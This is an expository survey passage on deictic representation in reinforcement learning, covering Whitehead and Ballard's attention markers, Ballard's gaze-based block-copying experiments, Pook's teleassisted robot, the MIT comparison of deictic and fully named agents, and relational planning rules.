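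John Loch and Singh showed in 1998 that traces could find the best memoryless policies in grid worlds, and Crook and Hayes repeated the test on Littman's grid. They compared Q-learning with SARSA, a close relative whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. Each method ran 100 times for a million steps, with and without traces. Random actions made up 20% of choices at first and none after 200,000 steps. When the agent could see its exact position, all four methods found the shortest routes within about 50,000 steps. When it saw only the eight neighbouring squares, the 100 runs ended like this:

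| Method | Best memoryless policy (416 steps) | Slower, but reaches the goal from everywhere | Fails from at least one start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step SARSA | 0 | 64 | 36 |
| One-step Q-learning | 0 | 81 | 19 |
| SARSA with traces (λ = 0.9) | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Q-learning with traces (λ = 0.9) | 48 | 22 | 30 |

Eligibility traces greatly improved the quality of the policies. The one-step methods never found the best memoryless policy, and their successful policies averaged 457 steps for SARSA and 487 for Q-learning. With traces, some runs found the best policy in under 6,000 steps. Traces did not make learning more reliable, however. Plain Q-learning ended with 81 satisficing policies and SARSA with traces ended with 80. Q-learning with traces did worse than either, and on average about a tenth of its policies kept switching in and out of the slower successful group.

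Crook and Hayes also tested all four methods on Whitehead's corridor. Every run with traces had the best policy by the first check, after 1,000 steps. Whitehead had claimed that one-step Q-learning couldn't learn the best policy for this corridor, yet just over 65% of the one-step runs learned it and kept it, apparently because random actions had stopped. Without them, an agent that always goes forward doesn't try the backward step again, so that step's inflated value does no harm. When Crook and Hayes kept 1% of actions random throughout, the number of successful policies kept rising and falling. Whitehead was therefore right about an agent that continues to explore, as a robot in a changing world has to.

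A better view can help when two places look alike but need different actions, whereas longer updates can't. In his thesis, Crook gave simple learners extra actions for changing their view and let them choose these alongside their other actions rather than in a separate phase for looking. The learners found satisficing policies in tasks that had none without the extra actions, and better policies in tasks that already had some. They also reached satisficing policies more reliably than either the lion procedure or U-Tree.

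### When merging situations helps

Whitehead and Ballard write that aliasing "can be a blessing or a curse". When the attention marker is on the green block, the agent ignores the colours and positions of most other blocks. Many different piles then share one internal state, and whatever the agent learns from one pile applies to all of them, much as Pengi's rules work for every bee. What matters is whether the merged situations have the same best action and the same value:

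| Merged situations | Effect | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Same best action, same value | Faster learning, nothing lost | Nothing needed |
| Same best action, different values (the corridor) | The agent could act correctly, but one-step learning may spread errors | Longer updates, a better view or memory |
| Different best actions (the grid) | The agent acts wrongly in at least one of them | A better view or memory |

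Both the lion procedure and McCallum's test for useful distinctions separate situations in the second row as well as the third. This protects one-step learning, but it can be too strict. Whitehead and Ballard admit that their agent couldn't learn Ginsberg's task of spelling "fruitcake" even with four markers. Four markers can confirm at most four of the nine letters, so no single view shows how much of the word is finished. Chapman's Blockhead doesn't need such a view, because its next step depends on the next letter and what is on top of the block it needs, not on how many letters remain. The lion procedure would still treat Blockhead's view as aliased, because the view's value does depend on how many letters remain.

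Only experiments can show whether representing blocks by role merges the right situations, and a group at MIT later compared this approach directly with naming every block. The answer also depends on the goal. Suppose a pile contains two identical green blocks, each with one block on top. If the goal is "the block I'm holding is green", the two are interchangeable, and representing them with the same internal state speeds up learning.

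If the reward comes only for the green block that a person pointed to at the start, identical views of that block and another green block have different values and call for different actions. No movement of the attention marker can produce a view that tells the blocks apart, so the lion procedure's main assumption fails. As with any object-fixed goal, the agent has to keep the original binding. Here it needs a third marker reserved for the chosen block and a bit that indicates whether the action marker is on the same block. If the learner also controls the third marker, it has to learn from the reward alone to leave it in place.

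## Ballard's deictic codes and the evidence from human gaze, 1992–1997

Whitehead and Ballard's agent had to learn where to put its two markers before it could reliably pick up the green block. People have a similar problem because their eyes see fine detail only in a small central region. In *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997) argued that looking at an object binds it to the current step of a task, much as placing a marker does in Pengi. They call such bindings deictic codes. If people can look again whenever a step requires it, they need to store very little of the scene.

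The argument concerns a time scale of about a third of a second. A neuron takes about 1 millisecond to fire, a small neural circuit takes about 10 milliseconds to operate, and a person takes about 50 milliseconds to notice something. An eye movement takes around 300 milliseconds, and a simple task such as dialling a phone number takes two or three seconds. The brain can't get new information by moving the body in much less than a third of a second, but in ten seconds it can plan ahead by internal simulation. The range in between allows just enough time to look up what to do next, and people move their eyes about three times a second.

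### Gaze as a pointer

Ballard and colleagues compare gaze with a pointer in a computer program. A pointer is a memory cell that holds the address of data instead of the data itself. In their example, from Pengo, the program stores bee A's weight, speed and number of stripes in three neighbouring cells starting at address 0011, and bee B's in three cells starting at 1000. The cell after the label the-bee-chasing-me contains 0011. If bee B takes the lead, the program changes that one cell to 1000, and the label then refers to B. Without a pointer, the program would have to copy all of B's data into the cells that held A's.

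The direction of gaze can be compared to an address in computer memory, with the world as the memory. When a person looks from one cup to another, the neurons connected to the centre of the retina start to carry information about the second cup. A grasp command can then send the hand to wherever the eyes are pointing, so the same command works for any object on the table.

A person can also attend to something without looking straight at it, so attention can act as another pointer. If a task needs more than these two pointers, working memory, which holds information for a few seconds, has to supply the rest. Robert Wilson, whose commentary appeared with the article, doubted that "pointer" means the same thing in all these cases. Gaze and attention connect the brain with something in the world, whereas working memory holds what has already been perceived. The difference matters for a robot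 too, because a camera aimed at a block already picks out that block, but a robot relying on a stored colour has to search for the block and may find the wrong one. Ballard and colleagues replied that the brain may reproduce the activity that accompanied the original look, and suggested the hippocampus as the likely place for this.

Ballard and colleagues also give a reason for using as few pointers as possible. A learner with M pointers and V routines may have to consider (MV)ˢ possible sequences to find the right one for a task of s steps. With five routines and seven steps, two pointers give ten million possibilities and three give about 171 million. They claim that a few pointers are enough for almost all complex behaviour. In their account, copying a tower of any height takes three: one for the place in the model, one for the place in the copy and one for the new block. Chapman's Blockhead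 used five because it also had to clear other blocks out of the way, but that number doesn't grow with the tower's height either.

### Locating and identifying

A pointer is useful only if the visual system can put it on the right object and identify what is there. Ballard and colleagues treat these as separate tasks. To locate an object, the brain searches the image for something that looks like it. To identify an object, the brain searches memory for a match to what appears at one place in the image. If an image has 1,000 places and the brain knows 100 objects, locating one object takes 1,000 comparisons and identifying the object at one place takes 100, but matching every place with every object takes 100,000.

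The group tested this division on real images. Their program describes each place in an image with 81 numbers, the responses of nine filters each applied in three colour channels and at three sizes. To find a spare yellow block, it compares the 81 numbers from a yellow block in the model with those at every place in the area that holds the spares. The best match becomes the target of the next eye movement. If there are two spare yellow blocks, either will do, as with Blockhead's spare letters.

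The program must also know where the spare blocks are after its gaze has moved. It does this by combining two transformations:

T(object → eye) = T(scene → eye) ∘ T(object → scene)

When the eyes move, only the transformation from scene to eye changes. If a cup is 10° to the right of the middle of the table and a person looks at a point 15° to the right of the middle, the cup is 5° to the left of their gaze. The same calculation lets the person reach for a cup that is out of view, but only if they have already stored its location, which uses up one of their few pointers. Pengi never had to store locations this way because the whole board was always visible.

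### Copying a pattern of blocks

To test whether people work this way, the group chose a task in which the purpose of each look would be clear. *Memory Use During Hand-Eye Coordination* (Hayhoe, Ballard and Whitehead, 1993) describes it. A screen showed a model made of eight red, green, yellow and blue blocks in a random arrangement, with spare blocks on the right and an empty workspace below the model. Participants used a mouse to drag spare blocks into the workspace and build a copy. A bite bar kept their heads still while the equipment recorded their gaze and the cursor every 20 milliseconds.

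The 1997 article gives results for seven people, whom the experimenters told only to work as quickly as possible. Experiments with real blocks and as many as 20 people showed the same pattern. Participants sometimes looked at the model as many as 18 times, although they would have needed only four looks if they had memorised it two blocks at a time.

Most block moves followed one of four sequences, depending on where the eyes went:

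| Where the eyes went | What the person already remembered | Time per block |
|---|---|---|
| Model, pickup, model, drop | Nothing | 3.0 s |
| Pickup, model, drop | Colour | 2.5 s |
| Model, pickup, drop | Location | 2.0 s |
| Pickup, drop | Colour and location | 1.5 s |

In the longest sequence, a person looks at the model to get the colour of the next block and then picks up a spare block of that colour. The person looks at the model again to see where the block goes, then puts it down. Every participant used this sequence most often. They used the shortest sequence almost exclusively for the last block or two.

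Ballard and colleagues show the frequencies in a bar chart without printing the values, but the average of 1.3 looks at the model per block gives some idea of them. If the four sequences covered every move, moves with two looks made up between 30% and 65% of the total, 30 percentage points more than moves with none. Participants must therefore have remembered a colour or a location fairly often.

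Hayhoe and Ballard's 1993 paper presents a simple model in which a person looks at the blocks to be copied whenever a needed colour or location is missing from memory. It estimates that a look for a colour also supplies the next block's colour 21% of the time, and that a look for a location also supplies the next location 11% of the time. With a special rule for the last block, the model closely matched the sequences in a sample of 100 block moves.

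The participants could have remembered more than they did, because when Hayhoe and colleagues let them study a model for ten seconds and then removed it, the participants could copy up to four blocks without error. With eight blocks, performance levelled off at about 60% correct. In another test, the model stayed visible but participants had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, and the task took about three times as long. Blurred peripheral vision probably doesn't explain the delay, because doubling or halving the block size didn't change the time.

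People relied more on memory when looking took more effort. With the model and the copy 70° apart, they looked at the model 1.0 times per block instead of 1.3. When all the blocks were the same colour, the figure fell to 0.7, because participants could remember and copy whole shapes.

Ballard and colleagues use these results to argue against two other explanations. The first is that people look at the model only because their eyes move faster than their hands, which leaves time to spare. They would also have had spare time with blocks of a single colour, yet they looked at the model much less. The second is that people look back to check an unreliable memory. Ballard and colleagues argue that a greater distance between model and copy should then have led to more checks, but it led to fewer. This argument is weaker, because each check also takes more effort when the distance is greater.

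### Colour changes during an eye movement

The number of looks shows how often people inspected the model, but not what they retained from earlier looks. To test this, the experimenters changed the colour of an uncopied block in the model while a participant's eyes were jumping towards the model. The jump took about 50 milliseconds, and the change was almost always complete before the eyes landed. They made a change on about a quarter of looks at the model. The experimenters then measured how much longer three participants looked at the model when the changed block was the one they were about to copy.

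Looking time rose by only about 50 milliseconds if the change came before the participant picked up a spare block, and by 129 milliseconds if it came after. Before the pickup, participants seem to have retained little about the colour of the next block, even though they had already looked at the model several times. After the pickup, they were holding a block of the old colour and needed to find where it went.

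Participants usually didn't notice the change. They looked at a neighbouring block in the model that matched the colour of the one they were holding, and put their block in the corresponding place in the copy. Their reference to the model was therefore role-following, since it moved to another block of the right colour. This did no harm because they had to copy every block eventually, just as Pengi has to kill every bee.

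In a related experiment, the group changed the colours of several uncopied blocks, then told participants and asked how many had changed. The most common answer was one, while the most common true number was seven.

The timing results come from only three people. The smaller increase wasn't zero, so some memory of the colour may have survived, and part of the larger increase came from the extra look at a neighbouring block. Still, the contrast suggests that what people retain depends on what they need for the next step, not just on what they have seen.

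### Pointing a robot at a door

Polly Pook and Ballard used the same idea to control a robot. In ordinary teleoperation, a person guides every movement of a distant robot, which is tedious and becomes very awkward when signals are delayed. In their alternative, teleassistance, the operator gives a few hand signs and the robot does the rest. Pook and Ballard (1994) tested it by having a robot arm with a many-jointed hand open a door. Operators wore a device that measured their own hand movements, so the robot didn't have to recognise the signs through a camera.

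The task took three signs:

1. The operator points at the door handle, and the robot reaches in that direction for as long as the operator keeps pointing.
2. The operator gives a sign to halt, and the robot stops.
3. The operator shapes a hand as if to grip the handle. The shape tells the robot which grip to use and sets up coordinates centred on the palm. The robot closes its fingers towards the centre of these coordinates, adjusts its grip by force, and opens the door.

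The signs don't name the handle or specify its position in the room. Changing the hand shape lets the same grasping program work on a doorknob, a mug or a spatula. In another task, Pook guided the robot as it flipped a plastic fried egg.

The operator had to control the robot for only 22% of the time it took to open the door. According to a University of Rochester press release, the robot opened the door much more reliably with the signs than alone, but the release doesn't give success rates.

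Teleassistance is an early case of a person giving a robot a goal by pointing, although the signs conveyed only part of it. The person pointed to show the robot where to reach, and a small program that the designers had already written determined what it did there. The program had states for reaching, pausing and opening.

The pointing sign also specified only a direction, so it wouldn't have distinguished between two handles in the same line. The operator could watch the arm and correct it, much as Sonja's adviser could say "No, the other one!" Some robot systems of 2025 and 2026 instead use a click or gesture to mark an object in the camera image.

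### Objections from the commentators

Julie Epelboim objected that the block patterns had no meaning or use and that the experiments gave people no chance to learn them. By contrast, a three-year-old can assemble a simple toy truck without looking at the picture. Epelboim predicted that people who built the same block pattern repeatedly would look at the model less and eventually stop. She had seen something similar with experts solving geometry problems. In one problem, they spent some time looking around inside a triangle they had to imagine. When they got a similar problem later in the session, they solved it without looking around inside the triangle.

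Ballard and colleagues agreed that their account lacked learning. They described an experiment in which people repeatedly assembled the same object from toy construction parts. Between the first and eighth assemblies, the number of looks at the model fell almost fourfold, but people still looked more than once per part. By the 25th assembly, they could memorise the construction. This supported Epelboim's prediction, though people kept relying on looking for many assemblies.

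Epelboim also described an experiment in which people tapped two, four or six targets in order, ten times in a row. They became faster and searched less, but they always looked at a target just before tapping it, even when there were only two to remember. She concluded that these looks guided the hand rather than saved memory. The same may be true of looks at the pickup and drop points in the block task. But guiding the hand can't explain the looks at the model, because the hand never goes there.

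Sally Bogacz asked why the sequence with the most looks took twice as long as the one with the fewest, if deictic strategies simplify a task. She suggested that people looked so often because the task was new and they were monitoring it carefully. Ballard and colleagues replied that looking is faster than memorising the model, and that an unfamiliar task is exactly where deictic reference is useful.

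Memorising the whole model before copying it would save very little time and cause many errors. Copying eight blocks at 3 seconds each takes roughly 24 seconds, while studying the model for 10 seconds and then copying them at 1.5 seconds each takes roughly 22. People who studied a model of that size for 10 seconds were only about 60% correct.

Bogacz also objected that deictic strategies don't require a body. She argued that a brain in a vat could use them, although its symbols wouldn't refer to anything. Ballard and colleagues accepted that people can also use such strategies without visible movements, and said they had designed the block task to make those movements visible. Pengi supports Bogacz's point, since its markers moved around the image without any eyes. But a robot needs the connection to the world that a brain in a vat lacks, because its goal has to refer to a real block.

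Bryson and Lowe, in *Cognition Without Representational Redescription*, supported the general approach but proposed another account of how the brain binds its pointers. Neurons that represent different features of one object may fire in step, about 40 times a second. Only a few groups of neurons can fire at different points in the cycle without interfering, which would explain why people have so few pointers. Ballard and colleagues had attributed the small number to the effort of searching, the small number of pointers most tasks require, and how fast memories fade. They replied that there was little direct evidence that the brain uses synchronous firing to bind pointers.

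A robot designer can choose the number of markers without settling that dispute. Another of Bryson and Lowe's points applies more directly to robots. They observe that systems without a world model instead put the information it would have held into a complicated, specialised control program. Pengi's gates and the states in Pook's door-opening program are examples.

### Later tests of how much people store

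More recent experiments confirm that people use little memory when they can look again, and show that limited memory capacity isn't the only reason. In *Regulating Memory Use*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked people to copy six tilted bars from a model that was visible only while the cursor was on it. In one experiment, 60 participants placed an average of 1.4 bars after each look when the model was close and 1.6 when it was further away. At both distances, the number of bars a participant placed per look was unrelated to their memory capacity, which the experimenters measured separately (the correlations were 0.02 and −0.02). In a second experiment with a time limit, people with a higher capacity remembered a more consistent amount from one look to the next.

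Participants in Ballard's task looked 1.3 times per block, so they copied about 0.8 blocks per look. Zheng's participants may have remembered more because moving a cursor to the model takes more effort than glancing at it. Zheng and colleagues excluded three of their 126 recruits from the main analyses because those three placed all six bars after a single look.

In *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour*, Kumle, Li and colleagues (2026) combined data from 220 people who had copied arrangements of eight objects in virtual reality. They measured memory for an object's identity separately from memory for its location, because a person needs the identity to pick the object up and the location to put it down. Some people consistently relied on memory more than others. A group of 100 also took standard tests of memory capacity and attentional control,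 but the scores didn't explain the difference.

In *Persistent resampling of external information despite 25 repetitions*, people searched for the same items 25 times and still looked back at the pictures showing what to search for. This counts against Bogacz's suggestion that people look repeatedly only because a task is new. The toy assemblers, however, had learned their object after about as many repetitions, so the effect of practice seems to depend on the task.

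Bensinger, who worked with Ballard's group, hid the model whenever participants were placing blocks in the workspace, and they looked at it about as often as before. Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues (2024), in *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability*, instead hid the model intermittently, which made it harder for participants to judge how much time or effort another look would take. They concluded that people leave information in the world until they need it only if it is constantly available. A robot has the same reason to store what it sees if a person's arm keeps blocking its view of the table.

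## A direct test of deictic representation in learning, 2001–2003

A program that learns from reward has to find out where to look, unlike the people in Ballard's experiments. Whitehead and Ballard had shown that such a program could learn with markers, but not that it learned better than one that saw the whole scene and had a name for every block. Leslie Kaelbling's group at MIT compared the two and found that the program with names learned better, though they had expected the opposite.

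### Why the group expected markers to help

In *Learning in Worlds with Objects*, Kaelbling, Oates and colleagues (2001) planned an agent that would learn tasks such as picking up a green block, copying a stack or building a very high tower. A simple way to describe its world is to list true-or-false facts about named blocks, such as "block 2 is red" or "block 3 is on block 5". With three colours and n blocks, the list has 3n facts about colour and n² about stacking, which makes 40 facts for five blocks and 460 for 20.

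Names also make rules repetitive. "Pick up any green block that has nothing on top" is a single rule in a logic with variables. With named blocks, it needs a separate case for each block, and each case has to check that no other block is on top. A learner may have to discover every case separately.

Variables would remove the repetition, but the group didn't know an effective way to learn about objects in uncertain worlds. Deictic representation seemed to offer much of the same benefit with existing learning methods. In one of their examples, the agent learns that if the block it is looking at is red and it picks that block up, the block it is holding will be red. Like Pengi's rules for bees, this rule applies to every block without variables. Extra blocks on the table also don't increase what the agent perceives at one moment.

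Kaelbling and colleagues foresaw that an agent perceiving only a few marked objects would need memory to combine its successive views, which would make learning harder.

### Three agents and two small worlds

Finney, Gardiol and colleagues reported the comparison in a 2002 conference paper, *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*. They used a simplified version of Whitehead and Ballard's task. The table consists of three fixed blocks. A red block sits on a green one, and the agent has to move the red block and pick up the green one. A second world adds a blue block as a distraction. *Learning with Deictic Representation* (Finney, Gardiol and colleagues, 2002), a longer account, gives the rewards as 5 for picking up the green block, −0.2 for a failed action, such as trying to lift the table, and −0.1 for any other action.

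The group compared three agents:

- The full agent has a name for every block. It perceives each block's colour, which stack the block is in and which block is underneath. It can pick up a block by name, move its hand left or right, and put down what it is holding.
- The focused deictic agent has a focus and one other marker. It perceives the colour of the block under the focus, whether that block is in its hand, and whether the other marker is next to the focus.
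- The wide deictic agent has the same markers but also perceives the block under the second one.

Both deictic agents have twelve actions. Four move the focus one place up, down, left or right, and four send it to something red, green, blue or table-coloured. One picks up the block under the focus, which works only if nothing is on top of it, and one puts the held block on the stack under the focus. The last two bring the second marker to the focus or send the focus to the second marker. Whitehead and Ballard's agent could also jump to the top of a stack. Finney and colleagues left this action out because they wanted actions that would suit any task with blocks.

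They give these sizes for the representations:

| | Focused deictic | Wide deictic | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying states, red and green blocks | 1,200 | 1,200 | 5,760 |
| Underlying states, with the blue block | 8,640 | 8,640 | 172,800 |
| Possible observations, red and green blocks | 512 | 4,096 | About 10 billion |
| Possible observations, with the blue block | 512 | 4,096 | About 3 trillion |

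The first world has 12 arrangements of the blocks. For the full agent, the five blocks, including the table, can be named in 5! = 120 ways, and two yes-or-no facts multiply the total by four, which gives 5,760 states. For the deictic agents, the 5² = 25 possible positions of two markers replace the 120 ways of naming the blocks. The full agent's observation counts include impossible observations, such as two blocks each on top of the other. These counts are also imprecise, since the group's own formula gives 7.7 billion and 1.4 trillion.

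These figures understate the size of the deictic representations in practice, because both deictic agents also needed a record of past observations and actions. With one past step, the focused agent's input has 512 × 12 × 512 possible values, or about 3 million. With three past steps, it has about 119 trillion, which is more than the full agent's input has.

### What the agents learned

The group used two learning methods, both based on SARSA. One, neuro-dynamic programming, uses a small neural network for each action to estimate that action's value from the current observation and any past steps.

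The other method was the G algorithm, which Chapman and Kaelbling introduced in 1991. Like McCallum's U-Tree, it uses a tree to group observations, and adds a permanent branch when a distinction, such as whether the hand is full, helps predict reward. It keeps statistics on every distinction it might add next. Finney and colleagues extended it to consider past observations and actions, as U-Tree does, and expected it to do better than the networks because it could ignore irrelevant details.

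Each agent alternated between 200 actions of learning and a 100-action test with learning switched off. A score of 0 meant taking the worst possible action at every step, and 1 meant matching the best policy for its representation, so the scores allowed for the deictic agents' longer routes. One action in ten was random, even during the tests. The group averaged results over 10 runs of up to 2 million training actions in the first world and 5 runs of up to 5 million in the second.

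The group published the learning curves as graphs without values, so the results show which agent did better but not exactly by how much. With neural networks, the full agent did best in both worlds. The group had expected the blue block to hurt the full agent more than the deictic agents. Instead, both deictic agents did worse than they had without the block, although their task and their set of possible observations had not changed.

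The deictic agents with the tree learned faster at first than any agent with a network. They stopped improving when the tree reached its size limit and never did as well as the full agent with a network. The full agent made no progress with the tree.

Sarah Finney's master's thesis, *Exploring Deictic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Finney, 2003), reports similar experiments without random actions during the tests. In the first world, every deictic agent with a network found a good policy at some point but didn't keep it, while the full agents seemed to settle on the best policy and keep it. The deictic agents could therefore represent a good policy, and the problem was how they learned.

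### Losing the place

The group's first explanation was that deictic agents have more trouble finding the goal by trial and error. To measure this, Finney and colleagues let agents act at random and counted the steps until one picked up the green block, averaging over 10,000 trials for each arrangement. As they added blue blocks, the deictic agent's average grew much faster than the full agent's.

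The deictic agent also needs more actions, at least six against the full agent's four, because it has to move its focus. The conference paper gives nine, for a policy that checks each time whether the block is clear. To test whether the extra actions mattered, the group gave the full agent a seven-action task, with two red blocks on the green one. Its time grew somewhat faster than before, but still much more slowly than the deictic agent's.

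They then removed the two actions that link the focus and the second marker, in case the deictic agent had too many choices, but this barely helped.

Changing the pick-up action did help. In the new version, the agent picks up the top block of whichever stack the focus is on, so it no longer has to put the focus on exactly the right block. The deictic agent's time then grew at about the same rate as the full agent's.

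By the group's rough estimates, a random action at the start has about one chance in eight of advancing the full agent, and no action sets it back. When a deictic agent with the original actions has its focus on the red block, only one action in twelve, picking up the block, makes progress, and a random action has a 48% chance of moving the focus off the block.

With the new pick-up action and neural networks, the deictic agents learned about as fast as the full agent in the first world and slightly faster in the second. They could now use a policy that needs no memory:

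1. Look at the green block and pick up the top block of its stack.
2. If the hand is now full, look at the table.
3. When looking at the table, put the block down, then start again.

However, none of the agents generally learned the best policy. The full agent had to learn a policy for every way of naming the blocks, and the deictic agents' best policy still depended on remembering where the focus of attention had been. Finney and colleagues also found the remedy unsatisfying because it worked by making that focus matter less.

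### When history doesn't help

A deictic agent looking at the red block can have the same view whether that block is on the green one or already on the table. The agent should pick up the red block in the first case and look for the green one in the second.

Memory can sometimes show the agent which case it is in. If it has just looked up from the green block, the red block must be on top of it. In their longer account, from April 2002, the group assumed that the agent could always use its history to tell such cases apart, but Finney and colleagues reported in the conference paper that this was wrong. If the agent was looking at the table and then sent its focus to something red, its last step fits both cases. A longer record helps only if it includes a more informative look, and an agent that keeps switching between the table and the red block can fill a record of any length without one.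 Adding a fixed amount of history therefore doesn't restore the Markov property.

The agent could solve the problem by looking at the green block and then up. But it has to learn from rewards that this is worth doing, and those rewards are confusing until it already does it. Finney and colleagues regard this circularity as the fundamental problem with relying on a short history.

More history improved learning to some extent. In the larger world, Finney found that deictic agents that remembered one past step made no progress, while some of those that remembered three learned the task. She suggests that when one action must follow another, an agent with a short memory learns nothing useful until it happens to take them back to back. A longer history still includes the first action several steps later.

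The successful agents learned fragile policies. They used the shortest sequence: look at the red block, pick it up, look to one side, put it down, look at the green block and pick that up. Each action depended mostly on the previous one. If a random action interrupted the sequence, or if someone put the red block back, the agent could not tell whether the green block was clear. When one action in ten is random, the chance of completing six steps without a random action is about 53%.

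A more robust policy looks up from the green block before every attempt to pick something up. This takes two extra steps, so it earns less whenever nothing goes wrong.

### The growing tree

Another problem with the tree-building method was that the trees kept growing, and the group had to limit them to 10,000 nodes to avoid running out of memory. The full agent's trees grew so much because they had to cover many ways of naming the blocks. Finney calculated that such a tree needs 113 final groups just to choose which block to pick up when the hand is empty. The distinctions under consideration add another 6,667 nodes to this part alone, more than double the limit of 3,000 in her experiments.

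The deictic trees grew because the value of a situation depends on what the agent does next, and the agent's policy kept changing. The group demonstrated this in a small maze. A corridor runs south through five cells, and the agent perceives only which sides of its cell have walls. The second and fourth cells look the same because each has an opening to the east, but the second cell's opening leads to a dead end and the fourth's leads to the goal.

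In one run, the tree first learned to send the agent east from both of these cells. It then added a distinction based on the agent's last action to separate the eastern dead end from the one at the southern end of the corridor, even though the two have walls on different sides. The last action was a good clue to the agent's location because, under the policy at the time, the agent had usually just moved east when it was in the eastern dead end.

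The new branch let the agent follow a more complicated policy, and the tree then needed more branches to describe that policy's values. Branches were permanent, so any useful distinction the algorithm found later had to appear again under each unnecessary branch. When the researchers held the policy fixed, the trees grew few or no unnecessary branches, which supports their explanation.

Different histories can also lead to the same situation. Looking up from the green block has the same result as looking down, then up twice, but the tree may put the two histories in separate groups and learn about each from scratch.

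Finney tried two repairs. In one, she let a tree grow for a while and then used its policy to grow a new tree. The trees were smaller, but the agents learned no better. In the other, she let the tree make distinctions based on a past observation paired with the action that followed it. Every agent then found the best policy at some point, but later lost it.

### Finding a good policy and losing it

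To find out why, Finney hand-built a tree that could represent a good policy, so the agent had to learn only the values. The agent still kept finding the policy and then losing it.

She traced the problem to one group of situations, in which the agent is looking at the green block with an empty hand and hasn't just looked up from it. The red block may still be on top, and the agent could look up to check. Picking up the green block without checking is faster if the block is clear, but fails if it isn't.

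Finney analysed a simplified version with a reward of 2 for success, penalties of 0.2 and 0.1, and a discount of 0.9. If the agent follows the good policy of looking up first, her formulas give these values:

| Action | Red block still on top | Green block clear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Pick up | 0.87 | 2.00 | 1.43 |

An agent that follows this policy perfectly meets each case equally often, so it learns the averages in the last column. Looking up is better by only about 0.01. If the covered case happens to make up less than 48% of the visits, picking up seems better and the agent switches to it.

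The agent then gets stuck whenever the red block is still there, because it keeps trying to lift a covered block. The value of picking up falls to −2 in that case, and the agent goes back to looking up. Following the good policy therefore makes the bad one look attractive. With a discount factor just under 0.89, the switch happens even if both cases are equally common.

This resembles the corridor in which Whitehead and Ballard's agent kept changing policies, although in that corridor the same action was right in both cells that looked alike. Finney also tried learning from the full return of each episode instead of the estimated value of the next situation. The policies became much more stable, but the agents learned more slowly and still sometimes went back to unsuccessful policies.

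### What the comparison leaves open

Finney concluded that standard reinforcement learning fails with a deictic representation unless the method explicitly handles the hidden parts of the world. Her evidence supports this for agents that start with general-purpose actions and learn both where to attend and what to do from reward alone. The effect of the new pick-up action shows that the result depends heavily on how much the task relies on the focus of attention.

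The experiment varied both how agents referred to blocks and how many blocks they saw, so it couldn't isolate the effect of naming by role. The full agent had names and saw every block, while the deictic agents had markers and saw one or two. Finney and colleagues point out that an agent with a marker for every object would effectively have the full representation. A better test of naming alone would let two agents see every block but let only one refer to blocks by role. The full agent did better than the deictic agents even though the group had made its task harder in one respect, by reassigning the names at random after every success.

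The worlds were also very small. Finney and colleagues expected the deictic agents to overtake the full agent once there were enough blocks, but they tested learning with only one extra block. They thought neither representation looked promising in the long run, because the full description keeps growing. They suggested searching for good policies directly, learning a model of how the world changes, or using a logic with variables. Kaelbling later worked with Pasula and Zettlemoyer on learning rules with variables, in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*.

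All three agents had the same goal, to pick up the green block, and the deictic agents could check whether they had reached it as easily as Whitehead and Ballard's agent could. The experiment therefore tested how an agent learns to reach a goal stated by role when it also controls what it sees. It provides little evidence about whether such a goal is easier to connect to perception.

Pengi's designers decided where the markers should go, so the program never had to learn this from reward. A person who points at a block also removes part of the learning problem, because the robot doesn't have to discover which block matters. It still has to keep track of that block, and the MIT experiment didn't test this. Finney thought a teacher might also help by leading a deictic agent through increasingly complex worlds, but she didn't try it.

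Later systems have learned to look and act together using additional training signals. In *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, Shang and Ryoo (2023) trained one policy for acting and another for looking. Besides the task reward, their agent received a reward for choosing views that made it easy to infer its last action. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), the agent's learned viewing did better than random viewing or systematic scanning, and a memory of recent views contributed to the result.

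The robot in *Eye, Robot* (2025) learns where to point its camera by reinforcement learning, but its reward depends on how well a second policy, trained on demonstrations, predicts the arm's actions. *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026) describes other robots that copy camera movements from human demonstrations or use human gaze. From these signals, a robot can learn whether a look was useful long before it completes the task, whereas the MIT agents could learn this only from the eventual reward.

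## Deictic reference inside planners and robot learners, 2007–2024

The deictic agents in the MIT experiments of 2002 saw only one or two blocks at a time, and they learned less well than an agent that saw every block. Most later systems avoid this problem by keeping a description or picture of the whole scene and using roles for one job, such as predicting what an action will do or comparing places to put a block. The designer still has to decide how the system chooses the object for each role, and rarely leaves that choice to be learned from reward alone.

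### Rules that find their own objects

The MIT group had suggested using a logic with variables, and Pasula and colleagues (2007) developed one. Their agent learns rules that predict the effects of its actions and plans with them. It starts from a complete list of facts about every object, such as on(c001, c002). The perceptual system makes up the names when it builds the list, so c001 may be a different block next time. Pasula and colleagues call such names skolem constants, in contrast to intrinsic constants such as BLOCK-37, which always refer to the same object.

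Planning languages traditionally require an action to list every object it may change. Picking up a block also affects whatever is underneath, so the action is written pickup(X, Y), where X is on Y. With ten blocks and a table, there are 100 combinations, and the planner has to reject most of them because X isn't on Y. Pasula and colleagues shorten the action to pickup(X), which leaves ten possible actions. Their rule describes Y by its relation to X, and they call this description a deictic reference. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) later adopted these rules for planning, partly because they reduce the number of possible actions.

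One of their example rules, for an unreliable gripper, has these parts:

- **Action:** pickup(X)
- **Deictic reference:** Y is a block, and X is on Y
- **Conditions:** the hand is empty, and Y's height is less than 10
- **Outcomes:** with probability 0.7, X is in the hand and Y is clear; with probability 0.1, nothing changes; with probability 0.2, something happens that the rule doesn't describe, such as a stack toppling

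Suppose c001 is on c002, c002 is on the table, and the hand is empty. The planner considers pickup(c001), which makes c001 the X in the rule. The agent searches its list for a block underneath c001 and finds only c002, so c002 is Y. The conditions hold, so the agent predicts a 0.7 probability that it will end up holding c001.

If the description fits no object, or more than one, the rule doesn't apply. A block resting directly on the table has no block underneath it, so a companion rule requires Y to be a table and gives a success probability of 0.8. A block lying across two others has two candidates for Y, so neither rule applies. The agent then uses a default rule, which in this example predicts no change with probability 0.6 and an unspecified change with probability 0.4.

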